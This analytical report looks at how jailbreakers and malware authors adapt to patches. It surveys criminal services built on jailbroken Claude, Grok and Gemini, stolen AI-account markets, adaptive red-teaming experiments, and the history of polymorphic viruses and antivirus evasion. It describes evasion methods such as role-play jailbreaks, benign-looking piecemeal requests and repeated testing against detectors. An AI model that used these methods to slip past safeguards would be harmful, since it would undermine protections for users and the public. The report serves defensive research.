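Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for Google, judged that the underground market for AI tools "matured" in 2025, with more products that combined several functions. Sellers' adverts are still unreliable. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described Xanthorox, which its seller promoted as a custom-built, private model for writing malware. It actually ran on several companies' products, including Google's Gemini, joined together with open-source software.

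Google disabled the accounts and projects it could link to Xanthorox, but did not report what the seller did next. The service already used other models, so losing Gemini may not have stopped it.

Other sellers have also relied on mainstream models. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking seller called Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) described research by the security company ThreatDown into Kriminal.ai, which resells jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. Kriminal.ai is on the open web, appears in Google search results, and publicly lists five subscription levels.

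A leak revealed how another service worked. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reported on an analysis of its source code by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and a group at ITMO University. The service ran on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to play an AI with no restrictions. Two advertised features, scanning networks automatically and generating polymorphic viruses, didn't exist, and the chatbot mostly paraphrased public articles about security. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

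Positive Technologies sells protection against hackers, so it would gain from making criminal AI sound dangerous. That makes this unflattering finding about criminal AI more believable. The same study also estimates that open-weight models now match closed ones on hacking tasks. That claim suits the company better, so it deserves more caution.

The article puts the price of such services at $60 to $700. *ChatGPT для плохих парней* (Antipov, 2026) gives a price of only $8 a month for MessiahGPT, which launched in August. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the security company Trellix found MessiahGPT's sellers promoting it to criminals as an uncensored AI. The prices vary too widely, and the products differ too much, to show whether better safeguards have made working jailbreaks more expensive.

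*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. Such a service appeals most to people who are tired of prompts that stop working. If patches lead them to substitute Luciferus for jailbreaks, the number of people looking for new jailbreaks may even fall.

### Stolen accounts with a guarantee

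The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using somebody else's AI access without permission. In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* found that the buyers of stolen access included people whom AI services had banned and people in countries under sanctions, so banning a user can create a customer for a stolen account. Other thieves wanted free AI for themselves, so growth in LLMjacking doesn't measure demand for jailbreaks.

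TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports Google's finding that by 2026 some groups were breaking into companies while others, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", were pooling the stolen access and reselling it. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the example of Jet Night, which offered supposedly unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. In one incident, an attacker sent over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. Google estimated that Jet Night had cost the victim nearly $1 million.

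Sellers know that AI companies will close some of these accounts, and they plan for it. Google's chief threat analyst told the Financial Times that some sellers replace banned accounts for free, according to 龙玥's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. The discounts reach 97%, which would cut a $200 subscription to $6. eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year* quotes an advert for shared ChatGPT Plus accounts, from $6.99 a month, with a one-month warranty.

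Not all of these accounts are stolen. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) found that criminals also resell the free credits that companies give to new users. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a public script that one Chinese hacking group had tried to use to get past checks against automated sign-ups, open premium accounts and cancel them immediately. Another group used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so that losing one account does not interrupt access.

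This makes ban totals such as Anthropic's even harder to interpret. A seller who replaces each banned account within an hour could add hundreds of bans to the total while serving the same customers with the same jailbreak.

Prices for AI access could rise because bans make it scarcer or because demand grows. SecurityBrief reports Google's estimate that average underground prices for AI accounts and keys more than doubled in 2026, but Google also says that demand rose sharply, so the increase doesn't by itself show that bans are working. Most of these figures come from companies that sell security services, and the victims who call in investigators are likely to be those with the largest bills.

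### Invention, copying and substitution

EscapeGPT is the best-documented case of copying, but Lin and colleagues found signs of copying elsewhere. Besides the paid services, they identified 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT that would produce malicious material, 174 of which ran on GPT-3.5. They recovered 179 different jailbreak prompts from 197 of these chatbots. This count may overstate the variety of techniques, because they counted different wordings and didn't group the prompts by technique. The prompts had much in common with 744 public jailbreaks, and "dan" was among the most characteristic words of one group.

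Criminals still relied on role play in 2026. The leaked Mistral service used it, and Google's February and May reports both describe Chinese hacking groups that posed as security researchers or told Gemini to act as a security expert. Google calls this a simple method. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that several of the AI tools on criminal markets were open source, so some sellers may not even have written the software they sell.

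The absence of new techniques from these reports is only limited evidence that sellers aren't inventing any, because a seller with a new jailbreak has good reason to hide it. The AI company would patch it and rivals would copy it. Investigators mostly see the services that leak, use traceable accounts or advertise widely. Trim and Kriminal.ai both needed jailbreaks that worked on current models when few public prompts did, so one or both may have invented a new one. Google says that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core safeguards of leading models by early 2026, but Google sells its own model and can judge only the attacks it knows about.

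Some attackers don't need a jailbreak because each of their requests looks innocent. HONESTCUE, a malicious program that Google found in September 2025, prompts Gemini for short pieces of code that download and run a file. Ordinary programmers make similar requests, and Google says a model without the context would be unlikely to identify them as malicious. A patch that blocked them would also block many legitimate requests.

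A seller can keep a criminal service going through substitution, without any change in the diversity of jailbreaks. Suppose a seller's customers send 1,000 harmful requests a week through one jailbreak, until the AI company bans the seller's accounts or patches the jailbreak. The table assumes that whatever the seller tries next works perfectly.

| What the seller does | Jailbreak techniques in use | New techniques | Harmful requests answered each week |
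|---|---|---|---|
| Opens new accounts and keeps the prompt (after a ban) | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Takes the same prompt to another company's model | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Switches to an uncensored model | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Invents a technique | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Closes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A count of jailbreaks falls to zero whether the seller switches to an uncensored model or closes. Either way, the company that made the original model would see the harmful requests stop. A researcher could tell the two cases apart only by following the customers or buying the service again, as Lin and colleagues bought the original services.

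A patch can reduce harm even if the seller keeps every customer and answers as many requests, because the substitute model may be worse. Customers who moved from a jailbroken Claude to the leaked Mistral service, for example, would have lost a capable assistant and received summaries of public articles instead. This benefit will shrink as open-weight models improve.

The range of models behind these services seems to have widened. In 2023, most of the models that Lin and colleagues could identify behind the paid services came from OpenAI, while the examples from 2026 include Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. Patches to OpenAI's models may have pushed some sellers to switch. But sellers also had far more good models to choose from by 2026, and the later examples are cases that happened to make the news, so they can't be compared directly with Lin and colleagues' systematic search.

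### Testing products for companies

Jailbreaks also have a legal market. Companies that offer customers a chatbot can buy software that attacks it automatically and reports which attacks succeed. This software loses its value if every model blocks all its attacks, so its maker has a commercial reason to add new ones when old ones fail.

Attack tools that are sold legally could be a useful source of evidence, because their vendors can publish dated lists of the attacks they add. No public study appears to compare such lists with patch dates or establish how often vendors update their attacks. Such a study would have to account for the fact that a vendor may add an attack because researchers have just published it, regardless of any patch. Vendors that advertise the size of their collections also have an incentive to count every variant as a separate attack.

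## Experiments in which defenders patch and attackers adapt

In an experiment, researchers can make two copies of a model, patch only one, and have the same attacker target both. If attacks on the patched copy become more varied than those on the other, the patches are the likely cause. The Fable 5 patch didn't allow this comparison, and field data rarely allow it.

Most of these experiments measure only how often attacks succeed, but two also compare how varied the attacks are. In both, attacks stayed more varied, at least for a while, when the defender kept patching. This was mainly because attackers facing a fixed defender repeated whatever worked. There is little sign that patches led to new techniques.

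### Patching after a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defender can block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing very few examples of it. The researchers took six strategies from earlier work, such as hiding a request in a cipher or gradually leading a conversation towards a forbidden subject. For each strategy, they gave a language model the examples and had it make 1,000 attempts to imitate them with other forbidden requests. They then retrained a safeguard classifier on the imitations and on harmless messages.

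After one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 on altered versions. Much of the benefit came from the imitations. Without them, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over both sets, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. A list of text patterns to block, which is a narrower defence, also did well on the original strategies but lost far more of its effect on the altered ones.

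The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger in real use, because the harmless messages used for training and testing both came from WildChat, and a company's customers might send kinds of harmless messages the classifier had never seen.

The altered attacks stand in for what jailbreakers might do after a patch, but the researchers chose them in advance. The altered cipher attack, for example, always used the same replacement code, whatever the new classifier blocked. No attackers reacted to the patch in this experiment, or to the weekly retraining when Piet and colleagues updated their detector on dated prompts. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the method worked might design new strategies to exploit it.

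### Attackers that revise their prompts

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) used two attack programs, X-Teaming and AutoDAN-Turbo, that read a model's answers and revise their prompts. The table gives attack success rates against DeepSeek-V4-Flash with no defence, with two existing defences that don't change, and with the team's own system, SED.

| Defence | Plain harmful requests | Ready-made jailbreaks | X-Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
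|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 39.9% | 97.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0% | 9.6% | 35.2% | 93.4% |
| SED | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% |

Le and colleagues conclude that a guard that almost completely stops a fixed attack still fails about one time in three once the attacker adapts. That figure is for X-Teaming, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo beat both static defences more than nine times in ten. A low success rate for old jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how a defence will cope with a persistent attacker.

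SED updates itself without retraining the model. After each conversation, a second copy of the model judges whether the answer was harmful. If it was, SED writes a rule that describes the kind of attack, the signs to look for and how to respond. It merges overlapping rules and groups related ones under a more general rule. Before the next task, it looks up the few most relevant rules and adds them to the model's instructions.

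When the system only stored records of past successful attacks and showed them to the model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42.3% of the time. Turning the records into general rules cut this to 28.1%, and organising the rules cut it to 17.8%. This is close to a direct comparison of narrow and broad patches, and the broad ones worked better against an attacker that could reword its prompts.

The team also compared a frozen defence with one that kept updating. X-Teaming attacked another model, GLM-5.2, and in one version SED stopped adding rules after the first 100 forbidden requests. Over the whole run, the attacker succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% with continued updates. This is the right design for studying how attackers react to patches, but the comparison covers only success rates, which don't show how many new techniques, if any, X-Teaming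 used in response to the updates.

Updating slightly lowered performance on legitimate tasks. On a set of harmless tasks for AI agents, the model scored 66.9% without SED, 64.7% with a frozen set of rules and 63.1% when SED kept updating during the tasks. The judge marked some tasks as harmful because they included a step that looked harmful by itself, even though the overall goal was legitimate. The resulting rules then blocked similar tasks. A defender that patches automatically after every suspected failure can accumulate false positives this way.

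### Fixed and updating defenders compared

The two experiments that measure variety train an attacker model with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes many prompts, a judge marks which ones succeed, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model played both attacker and defender, so the defence improved as the attacks did. For comparison, the team trained another attacker against a defender that never changed. Late in training, they had GPT-4o sort about 250 prompts from each attacker into 35 known tactics. They then calculated an effective number of tactics, the same measure as the effective number of attacks.

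In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) ran a similar comparison with separate attacker and defender models. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 forbidden requests. In one run the defender stayed fixed, and in another Tava retrained it on successful attacks after every second round. Tava measured how much the prompts for the same request differed in meaning, on a scale where the untrained attacker's spread is 1.

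| Measure | Fixed defender | Updating defender |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Liu and colleagues: share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Tava: spread after 12 rounds | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Tava: spread after 24 rounds | 0.52 | 0.55 |

In both experiments, the attacker that faced a fixed defender settled on a few successful approaches. Repeating a successful tactic did not reduce its reward, so the attacker had no incentive to try others. Liu and colleagues' updating defender learned to resist frequently used tactics, which made them less rewarding. This fits the selection explanation, in which a patch makes the attacks it misses more valuable.

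It is less clear that patching made attacks more varied than they were at the start. Liu and colleagues' attacker produced attacks that were only about 4% more diverse in meaning than the untrained model's, so updating the defender seems mostly to have prevented a loss of variety. This attacker also shared its weights with the defender, while the comparison attacker was trained only to attack, so the defender's updates were not the only difference between the two setups.

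The list of 35 tactics can't show whether the attacker invented anything, because GPT-4o had to assign every prompt, even one using a new technique, to a tactic on the list. Liu and colleagues also point out that the untrained model assigned a much lower probability to the trained attacker's text than to its own. Either new techniques or odd wording could cause that difference.

In Tava's experiment, the spread of attacks on the updating defender rose to 1.14 in the seventh round and then fell. Updates delayed this narrowing by about six rounds but did not prevent it. The delay is uncertain because Tava ran each version only once, and the two runs already differed by 0.16 before the first patch. Three earlier runs with updating defenders had spreads between 0.70 and 0.76 after 12 rounds, well above 0.50, so the delay is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table.

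The patches were weak, at about 12 small training steps each. Attacks that resembled the previous round's successes had an advantage over other attacks of about 13 percentage points when the defender had not changed and about 14 points just after an update. The patches therefore did little to change which attacks worked, and the attacker had little reason to look for others. The experiment can't show what happens when a patch nearly eliminates a technique, as Anthropic says its new Fable 5 classifier did.

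The three earlier runs come from *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026). In two of them, the spread jumped to 1.41 and 1.66 within the first two rounds of attacker training, before the defender's first update. If the update had come slightly sooner, these chance jumps would have looked like a reaction to the patch.

In one of these runs, two reasonable measures of diversity moved in opposite directions. The attacks became more evenly divided among broad families, raising the effective number of families (1 divided by the sum of their squared shares) from 2.5 to 3.6. But the prompts within each family became more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

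### Other experiments over many rounds

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also trained an attacker and a defender in turn. Their attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though the defender kept changing. One remedy from earlier research increased the variety slightly but was hard to tune, and another left the dominant strategy unchanged. The narrow attacks may have made the defender's protection uneven. The defender's failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 18.8% to 4.7%, but "Do Anything Now" prompts from the forums still worked 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%.

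The same study includes a rare test of how often the attacker and defender update. Normally the attacker trained for ten steps, then the defender trained for ten. In a variation, they took turns after every step, with the same total amount of training. The defender trained with rapid switching failed against forum prompts 28.2% of the time, compared with 22.9% under the normal schedule, but results varied by almost six points between repeated runs, so the difference may be chance. The test measured the finished defender's safety, not the variety of the attacks, and it changed the attacker's schedule along with the defender's.

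Other experiments make attacks varied by design, so they can't show that patches cause the variety. *DACE* (2026) builds diversity into the attacker's training. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attacker and a guard develop together, and the researchers save copies of both when the pool of attack strategies reaches 50, 75 and so on up to 200. They then run every saved attacker against every saved guard. This is a good way to tell whether the attacker has improved or the guard has got worse, but it again measures the success rate.

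The untrained simulated attacker in *Peer Pressure* (2026) almost never got a harmful answer, so it had too few successes to learn from and training stalled. The researchers first had to teach it six known families of tactics with about 4,000 examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that when both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than discovering new strategies. An attacker that starts with known tactics and then varies or combines them resembles a forum user who copies prompts more than the person who invents a technique.

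### What attackers learn from a refusal

Patches could also affect attackers by revealing information when they block an attack. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a guardrail that approves or rejects AI agents' actions. The attacker could read every message the guardrail sent after a rejection.

When the guardrail gave no explanation, 30.3% of attacks succeeded. With explanations based on hand-written rules, 39.3% did. The team then refined both the guardrail's decisions and its messages over four rounds against an adapting attacker. The refined version let 31.1% of attacks succeed, about the same as with no explanation, and agents completed 9.8 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks under attack. A company may therefore be able to tell honest users why it blocked them without helping attackers much, but an ordinary explanation can make attacks succeed more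 often. Most of the test scenarios involved hijacking an agent that was working for someone else, so the effect on jailbreaks could be larger or smaller.

Man and colleagues also kept testing the guardrail against old versions of their attacker, because training only against the newest version can reopen weaknesses that an earlier one had exposed. A company that tests each patch only against the latest jailbreak runs the same risk.

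### How automation changes the cost of a variant

In one of Le and colleagues' tests, AutoDAN-Turbo broke the undefended model on 98 of 100 forbidden requests, with a median of 3 attempts for each success. Against SED it succeeded on only 10, with a median of 11.5 attempts. (The median leaves out the 90 requests on which it failed, so it understates how much harder the attacker's task became.)

Suppose an attempt takes a person ten minutes and costs the owner of an attack program one cent. Going from 3 attempts to 11.5 then takes the person another 85 minutes and costs the owner another 8.5 cents. The time and price per attempt are invented, but they illustrate why a patch that makes a hobbyist give up may hardly affect someone with a program. Automation weakens deterrence and also reduces the need to invent new techniques, because a program can cheaply test many variants of an old one first.

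Building a good attacker can be expensive, though. OpenAI trained *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker, against a varied group of improving defenders, with as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this type. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2. Few criminals could pay for such a system, but Tava trained a much smaller attacker with one graphics processor per job.

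Wallace and colleagues say that stronger defenders force GPT-Red to discover stronger and more diverse attacks. Their graph of its training shows only the success rate against one defender over time, so readers can't tell from it whether GPT-Red found new techniques or improved old ones. They also found that an attacker that could revise its prompt after each answer succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Automated attackers benefit from feedback too, so a company can hinder them by limiting attempts per account as well as by patching.

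Defenders can also use these easily produced variants. Peng and colleagues' method turned one captured jailbreak into hundreds of training examples, which may cover rewordings that no attacker has tried yet. When both sides can produce variants this easily, variants become much less useful to an attacker, and a technique the defender has never seen becomes more valuable.

### From simulated attackers to real users

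Simulated attackers keep trying for as long as they are programmed to. Tava's continued for 24 rounds, whereas a hobbyist can stop after one refusal. These experiments therefore leave out deterrence, which could be the main effect of a patch on casual users. They also leave out switching between services, because the simulated attacker can't try its prompt on another company's model.

The simulated attackers also never lose an account, whereas a real attacker might lose one after dozens of failed prompts. That risk should favour attackers who can test their prompts elsewhere first, for example on an open-weight model.

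Simulated and real attackers differ most in their motives. The attackers in Tava's experiments were rewarded only for success, so repeating an old attack earned as much as finding a new one. Sellers of jailbroken chatbots have similar incentives, and they too mostly reuse what works. A plausible prediction from the experiments is that these sellers will keep using one technique until a patch makes it unprofitable, then look for alternatives. Other attackers want fame or bounties for new attacks, and simulations that reward only success probably underestimate how varied their attacks will be.

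Companies with automated updates could run a closer test on real users. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's chatbot classifier went through six rounds of updates in response to live traffic. A company with a similar system could give each update to a random half of its accounts, delay it for the rest, and count new jailbreak techniques in both halves. It would have to limit the test to jailbreaks that do little harm, since accounts without the update could keep using them. Prompts shared between the two groups would hide some of the patch's effect.

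## Antivirus software and polymorphic malware

Antivirus companies have been updating their products since the late 1980s, so they offer a much longer record of real attackers responding to patches than AI companies do. Over that time, virus writers learned to make every copy of a virus look different. Several of their steps were clearly responses to antivirus software, though the first probably wasn't. The later growth to more than a billion malicious files is much harder to explain, because most of those files are variants that software produced automatically.

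### Signature scanning

The first viruses that infected program files added an identical copy of themselves to each file. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), a short history by an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, explains how scanners used this to detect them. For each new virus, a researcher chose a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy and ideally nowhere else. The researcher's company added this sequence, called a signature, to a list, and the scanner searched the user's programs for every signature on the list.

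A signature is a narrow patch, much like the 2023 safeguard that recognised the wording of well-known ChatGPT jailbreaks. Signatures were easy to make, but scanners slowed down as the lists of them grew, so antivirus companies looked for shortcuts. Most viruses were small and sat at the beginning or end of a file, so a scanner could check less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners followed only the first instructions a program runs, since nearly all viruses were written to run as soon as the program started.

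Virus writers could exploit these shortcuts. Solomon's *A Brief History of PC Viruses* describes Commander Bomber, a 1992 virus by a Bulgarian who used the name Dark Avenger. The virus could place itself anywhere in a file, so scanners had to search the whole file or find a cleverer way to locate it.

### Encrypted viruses

An encrypted virus keeps most of its code scrambled. When the infected program runs, a short decryption routine at the front unscrambles the rest. Most encrypted viruses use a new key for each infection, so the scrambled part differs from one infection to the next. Nachenberg describes encryption as virus writers' response to better scanners.

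Virus encryption seems to have begun before there were antivirus scanners to evade. Cascade, one of the first encrypted viruses, appeared in 1987. Solomon, who sold antivirus software, says that companies like his began to appear in 1988, and that the reason for Cascade's encryption "was not clear". IBM didn't send its scanner to customers until September 1989. Cascade's author may have wanted to make the virus harder to study, or may just have enjoyed the puzzle. Later authors who copied the idea did have scanners to worry about.

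Antivirus companies soon learned to detect encrypted viruses by taking signatures from the decryption routine, which was the same in every copy. Many of these routines were so short that their signatures sometimes matched harmless programs. Nachenberg's team dealt with this by having the scanner try a few common decryption methods and check the decrypted code.

### 1260 and the Mutation Engine

A polymorphic virus changes its decryption routine as well as its key. The first was 1260, by Mark Washburn. It scattered useless instructions among the working ones and reordered the working ones where their order didn't matter. Virus Bulletin (1990), a monthly newsletter for antivirus researchers, analysed 1260 in its March issue and found that the longest sequence shared by all copies was three bytes (Solomon says two), which is too short for a signature. Its analyst thought 1260 was the virus most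 likely to have been designed to cause trouble for antivirus authors.

Washburn based 1260 on Vienna, a virus whose code had been printed in a book, and it spread as poorly as Vienna did. It had only one new technique, but the scanners of the time couldn't handle it. To detect 1260, a company had to write a special program that looked for the essential instructions in any of their possible arrangements. Many companies couldn't do this because they had been copying their signatures from the newsletter, from IBM or from competitors. Two years later, many products still missed Washburn's viruses.

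Washburn published the code, and Solomon expected imitators to use it. Hardly anyone did, although plenty of virus writers adopted the idea. By the end of 1991, a few dozen of the roughly 1,000 known viruses were polymorphic. So most virus writers had not adopted the technique that defeated signature scanning, even though it was public and worked.

Tequila, which appeared in Switzerland in April 1991, was the first polymorphic virus to spread widely. Its author hadn't meant to release it, but a friend stole a copy and planted it on disks that the friend's father distributed. A few scanners could detect Tequila by May, but the major ones didn't all do so reliably until September. In the meantime, a scanner that missed 1% of infected files left those files to start the next outbreak. Solomon describes users who cleaned their computers repeatedly until the only infected files left were ones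 the scanner couldn't detect. Scanning had selected the files that survived, without anyone inventing anything new after the virus was released.

In January 1992 Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a module that any virus writer could attach to a virus to make it polymorphic. The better antivirus companies quickly shipped a detector that caught between 90% and 99% of infected files, then worked on one that caught them all. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) recalls independent tests in which some scanners missed as many as 10%. The newsletter *The Engine that Kills! A Mutating Menance!* (Bishop, 1992) reports that by 11 May the antivirus company McAfee was telling customers they had nothing to fear from the engine.

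Researchers had expected the engine to produce large numbers of polymorphic viruses, but Solomon counted only one or two dozen that used it. Virus writers had realised that a scanner able to detect one of these viruses could easily detect the rest. This is one of the clearest cases of a patch changing what attackers did. The patch was broad enough to remove the advantage of using a popular tool, which discouraged copying.

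Several more engines appeared the next year. A Dutch group called Trident released one that was harder to detect than Dark Avenger's, then improved it, and two other groups, Nuke and Phalcon/Skism, released their own. Each engine needed a new detector, but all of them used the same basic technique of hiding an unchanging virus behind a changing decryption routine. This history fits the idea that the patch pushed attackers to diversify, but the groups were also rivals who wanted to impress one another, and they might have written their engines even if scanners had never caught up with the first.

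### Running the virus in an emulator

From about 1995, several companies added a broader defence that Nachenberg calls generic decryption. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything, so the scanner runs a suspect program in an emulator, a simulated computer where it can do no harm. If the program is infected, the virus's own routine decrypts its body. The scanner checks the simulated memory at intervals and detects the decrypted body with an ordinary signature.

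The number of possible decryption routines then matters much less. Some engines could generate billions of billions of billions of them, but they all decrypted the same virus. Nachenberg says that researchers could now add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months. The method also reduced false positives, because the scanner matched the body of the virus rather than a fragment of the decryption routine.

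It is hard to know when to stop the emulator. Most programs are clean, and users won't wait five minutes for each one to be checked. If the emulator stops too soon, a virus can escape detection by running through useless instructions before it decrypts anything. A virus could also use instructions that work on some real processors but not on the simulated one. Nachenberg warned in 1997 that viruses of this kind might be no harder to write than the existing ones.

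### Viruses that rewrite themselves

Metamorphic viruses rewrite their own code with each infection, so that different instructions do the same work. This leaves no unchanging body for an emulator to reveal. Beaucamps's *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* describes metamorphism as a response to emulation.

The early attempts were modest. Regswap, from December 1998, kept the same instructions and changed only which processor registers they used, so a signature with gaps could still match. Ghost, from May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines into any of 3,628,800 possible orders, but scanners could still search for the subroutines, which stayed the same. Zperm, from the same year, was much harder to detect because it had no constant sequence even in memory. Bistro, which two authors built from Zperm's code that October, could also insert useless code that ran for millions of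 steps, which Ször and Ferrie say challenged the emulator's speed.

| Step | Early example | Defence it got round | Antivirus reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Cascade, 1987 | Signatures from the body, though few scanners existed | Signatures from the decryption routine |
| Polymorphism | 1260, by March 1990 | Signatures from the decryption routine | Special detectors, then emulation from about 1995 |
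| Shared engines | Mutation Engine, January 1992 | The same | One detector for each engine, then emulation |
| Metamorphism on Windows | Regswap, December 1998 | Signatures, and later emulation | Signatures with gaps, then programs that analyse the code |

The table leaves out a long interruption, which began when 32-bit Windows replaced DOS, Microsoft's earlier operating system. DOS viruses had peaked in complexity in 1996 with Ply, which rearranged its own code as Zperm later did. Virus writers then had to learn how to infect 32-bit Windows, which by Ször and Ferrie's account set them back years. The first encrypted Windows viruses used exactly the same method as Cascade. Polymorphic ones followed, then metamorphic ones, in the same order as before.

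Antivirus software hadn't become weaker in 1996, so the drop in complexity must have come from the new operating system. Much of the later recovery also came from reusing known techniques on a new target. In a later talk, *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, Nachenberg accordingly names popular new platforms and improvements in antivirus technology as the two main sources of new kinds of virus.

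A comparison between platforms gives some support to the second. In 1997 Nachenberg judged DOS viruses to be generations ahead of those for other systems, and antivirus companies had concentrated their efforts on DOS. But DOS also had far more users, so more people were able to write viruses for it and there were more computers to infect. Those differences could have produced the same gap without any antivirus software.

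### Growth in the number of viruses

The early counts give a rough idea of whether virus writing sped up as scanners improved. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Solomon's figures and, for November 1996, Nachenberg's.

| Period | Known viruses | New viruses a month | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1990 to December 1991 | About 250 to 1,000 | About 60 | 6 months |
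| Mid-1992 to mid-1993 | 1,500 to 3,000 | 125 | 12 months |
| Mid-1993 to November 1996 | 3,000 to over 10,000 | About 175 | About 23 months |

More viruses appeared each month, but the rate of increase fell, including in the years when scanners began using emulation. The two men may not have counted in the same way, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign in these figures that better scanners caused a surge in new viruses.

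New variants also appeared for reasons other than evading scanners. In 1990 a Bulgarian bulletin board, a forum reached by telephone line, began to give full access to anyone who uploaded a new virus, and boards in other countries copied the idea. A member could download some code, change a few lines and upload the result, so the boards rewarded variants regardless of what scanners could detect. In August 1992 the first serious virus-making kits allowed people with no programming skill to produce viruses, and within a year people had used the kits to make dozens.

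Most of these viruses hardly mattered to users. In *Computer Viruses*, an IBM study, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) found that fewer than 10% of known DOS viruses had turned up in real incidents. Solomon says that Stoned, a simple virus written in 1987, caused over a quarter of all outbreaks. If one virus causes a quarter of outbreaks, the effective number of viruses (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares) is at most 16, even with 3,000 viruses in researchers' collections. Counting the viruses in collections would therefore have shown rapid diversification even though the same few viruses kept infecting users year after year.

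### Packing and server-side variation

Criminals who infect computers for money can disguise malware with a packer, a program that compresses or encrypts another program and adds code to restore it when it runs. Repacking the same malware with different settings produces a new file that old signatures may miss, so these criminals don't usually need a virus that mutates by itself. Criminals call this repacking "crypting", and some people sell it as a service.

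Criminals can also automate the process with server-side polymorphism, in which a server gives each victim a slightly different file. Researchers could take the Mutation Engine apart to see every kind of disguise it could produce, but when the software that makes the changes stays on the criminal's server, they see only the files it produces. The criminal can also replace that software at any time, whereas Dark Avenger couldn't update a virus that was already spreading on floppy disks.

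Files made in this way tend to appear on only one computer. Li, Roundy and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, measured how common such files were among users of Symantec's Norton products who had agreed to share data. In 2012, 75% of known malware files appeared on only one computer, and by 2015 the share was 86%.

Ordinary programs changed in much the same way as malware. Among all program files, the share seen on only one machine rose from 81% to 89%. The share seen on more than one machine therefore fell by 42%, compared with 44% for malware. Harmless one-machine files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. Many came from Microsoft's .NET system, which can compile a program separately on each computer, and others contained a customer's serial number. Nobody was trying to get these files past a scanner. The causes for malware were different, so the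 similar trends may be a coincidence, but the rise in unique malware files isn't good evidence of growing pressure from antivirus companies.

Malware authors also pack their files for other reasons. Li and colleagues point out that packing makes a program harder to take apart and harder to trace to its author, and that variety may be only a welcome by-product. Of 800 malware families (groups of related malicious programs), 60% had no files found on only one machine, although they faced the same antivirus products as the rest. Another 31% consisted entirely of one-machine files and accounted for over 80% of all such malware.

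### Scan4You and other testing services

The best evidence that criminals alter their files because of antivirus software comes from services that test malware before release. Legitimate scanning websites check uploaded files with many antivirus products but share those files with antivirus companies, which makes the sites unsuitable for criminals. Scan4You charged for similar checks and promised not to share anything.

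The US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* says that Ruslans Bondars ran the service from Latvia from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. One of them tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from a US retailer's customers. Another developed Citadel, a toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers, and built Scan4You into it so that Citadel's users could test files without visiting the Scan4You website. The court put the losses at $20.5 billion.

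A customer could crypt a file, test it, and repeat until none of the antivirus products detected it. This gives an attacker the same kind of help that Anthropic's government testers got from seeing its classifiers' scores, with no risk of losing an account. It also hides failed attempts from the defender. After a new signature blocks a file, the antivirus company may see only the replacement that works, which may reach victims the same day.

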